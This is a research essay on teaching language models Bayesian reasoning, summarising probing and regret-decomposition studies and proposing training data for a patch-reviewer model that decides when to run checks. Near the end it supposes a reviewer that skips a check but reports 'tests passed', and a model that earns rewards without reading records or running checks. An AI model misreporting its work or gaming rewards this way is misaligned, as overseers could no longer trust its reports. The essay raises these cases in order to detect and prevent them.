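Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) report in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that models trained only on invented flights also got better at recommending hotels and at web shopping with real products. Web shopping is a harder test because it is too complex for an exact Bayesian program.

A reviewer could learn about agents' reliability in the same way. An ideal reasoner that had seen an agent's first five patches would estimate the risk of the sixth, and a model could learn to imitate that estimate. But the flight task gives the model nothing to verify. The model receives evidence automatically after each recommendation and can't seek more before committing to one. Bayesian teaching can train a model to form a better prior, but these experiments don't show whether such a model would check a case when it should.

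### What the training changed inside the model

A model could imitate the Bayesian Assistant without forming anything like its beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, mainly Gemma 2 9B. The Bayes-trained version made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, and the oracle-trained version did so 69% of the time.

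The Bayes-trained model's mistakes were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to the Assistant's last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the oracle-trained model.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained simple programs, called probes, to read the user's likely preferences from the model's internal activity. The probes worked on both trained models from about a third of the way through the network, and their readings were closer to the Assistant's beliefs in the Bayes-trained model. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the activity. They averaged the model's activity over conversations in which the user clearly preferred, for example, cheap flights, and mixed this average into the activity for another conversation. If the model uses this information to recommend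 flights, its recommendation should change when the added preference favours a different flight and stay the same otherwise.

The Bayes-trained model correctly changed or kept its recommendation 77% of the time, with equal weight given to cases that called for a change and cases that didn't. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 50%, and the oracle-trained model scored 52%. The oracle-trained model contained information about the user's preferences but made little use of it, at least in the form this intervention supplied.

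Swapping the models' average beliefs raised the oracle-trained model from 52% to 61% and lowered the Bayes-trained model from 77% to 61%. So the Bayes-trained model had better beliefs and also used them better.

An ordinary program then calculated the best flight from the beliefs that the probes had found in each model. Using the Bayes-trained model's beliefs, it agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the model itself. Using the oracle-trained model's beliefs, it agreed 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model itself. The Bayes-trained model's remaining disagreements therefore come mostly from inaccurate beliefs, while the oracle-trained model also fails to make full use of the beliefs it has.

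Training that improves only a model's knowledge of a source or a case may therefore leave its decisions unchanged. As in the original study, the models in this one had no option to verify anything.

### Better estimates and better decisions

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured the two parts separately. They asked a model for a probability and for a decision, with the costs of each kind of mistake stated. They then divided the avoidable loss into two terms:

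total regret = belief loss + optimisation residual

The belief loss is the extra expected loss from acting on the model's stated probability instead of the correct one. The optimisation residual is the further loss or gain when the model does something other than act on its stated probability.

The flagged patch has a 27% chance of being bad. If accepting a bad patch costs $6 and rejecting a good one costs $4, accepting this patch costs $1.62 on average and rejecting it costs $2.92, so accepting is better. A reviewer that puts the risk at 50% should reject the patch by its own estimate, which gives a belief loss of $1.30. If it accepts anyway, the residual is −$1.30 and the total regret is zero. A reward based only on decisions would give it full marks for the right decision despite its badly wrong estimate.

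Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on invented data tables, weather forecasts and clinical notes, where the correct probability was always known. Rewarding accurate probabilities made the model's probabilities more accurate, but improved its decisions much less unless it could see its stated probability while deciding. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but barely improved the probabilities, and most of the benefit disappeared when the model had to state a probability first. The model may have learned to choose actions directly from the evidence.

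Two mixed methods improved both the model's probability estimates and its decisions. One rewarded the model for its probability on half of the examples and for its decision on the other half. The other had the model state a probability and then rewarded it for acting on that probability. The first method worked whether or not the model could see its own estimate, while the second worked well when the model could see it and less well when it couldn't. The results were broadly similar for Llama-3.1-8B.

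Some of the gains carried over to decisions where the model could also defer when the probability was neither high nor low. This is the closest any of these training experiments comes to a decision about checking. But deferring, like holding back a patch, has a downside even when it avoids a mistake, and it produces no evidence. A model that has learned when to defer still has to learn which check to run and what to conclude from the result.

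### Training data aimed at substitution

To teach a model to keep a track record separate from the result of a check, the training data need to include cases where the two disagree. Training also needs to let the model run a check, apply a penalty for running it, and reward the model for correctly reporting whether it did. The experiments above suggest how to build such data, although none of them involved training a model this way.

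The simplest component is a form of consistency training, which rewards a model for giving the same answer to two prompts that differ only in something irrelevant. As in the two-by-two test, a developer could show a reviewer model the same patch from a source with a good record and from one with a bad record, and reward it for reaching the same verdict. The reward would also have to depend on the verdict being right, because otherwise the reviewer could earn it by accepting every patch.

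However, applying this to every patch would teach the model to ignore records altogether, which is the error people make in the cab problem. The pairs should therefore include only patches that the available evidence settles, and the reward for the other patches should follow Bayes' rule. Labels that carry no information, such as a random filename, can go into the consistency pairs for any patch.

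Before any check, the model has to decide whether to pay for one. With the check described earlier, which catches 90% of bad patches, and a price of $1, the best choices are as follows, ignoring false alarms:

| Share of the source's patches that are bad | Loss from a bad patch | Average loss the check prevents | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 | $0.36 | Accept on the record |
| 2% | $1,000 | $18 | Check |
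| 50% | $20 | $9 | Check |
| 50% | $1,000 | $450 | Check |

A training set needs sources with good and bad track records, and cases with low and high stakes. A model trained on just the first and third rows could learn to check only sources with bad records, whatever the stakes. If it were trained on just the $1,000 rows, it could learn to check everything. Rewarding a model for the number of checks it makes would also teach it to check everything, and in Chen's survival game the model that checked most scored lowest.

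The results of Bayesian teaching suggest scoring this choice by what the evidence supported at the time rather than by how the patch turned out. If a reviewer skips a check on a $1,000 patch from the good source, the patch will still work 98% of the time, so a reward based on the outcome would reinforce skipping in most examples. In constructed data, the developer knows the true failure rate, so a program can calculate the average cost of each choice and score the model on that.

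The final report needs its own reward. Suppose two reviewers accept the $20 patches from the good source without checking. One writes that it relied on the record, and the other writes "tests passed". Both lose an average of $0.40 a patch, so any reward based on costs would be the same for both. A program can distinguish them by comparing each report with the log of what the reviewer ran.

The naming reward's failure in a single stage shows how such data can go wrong. If every flawed patch were longer than the sound ones, or if the prompt offered a check only when there was something to find, the model could earn the reward without reading the record or running the check. Sources with good records must also fail sometimes, and some examples should have several trusted sources agreeing on something false. Otherwise the model would learn the same lesson that left Qwen2.5-3B with 5.4% when both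 of its peers were wrong.

Tests after training should use sources, costs and kinds of flaw that the training left out. Sun and colleagues found that their gains carried over to new costs, which is encouraging for teaching models when to check. Gains may carry over less easily to new labels, since a model could learn to ignore the university names it saw in training and still be influenced by a filename.
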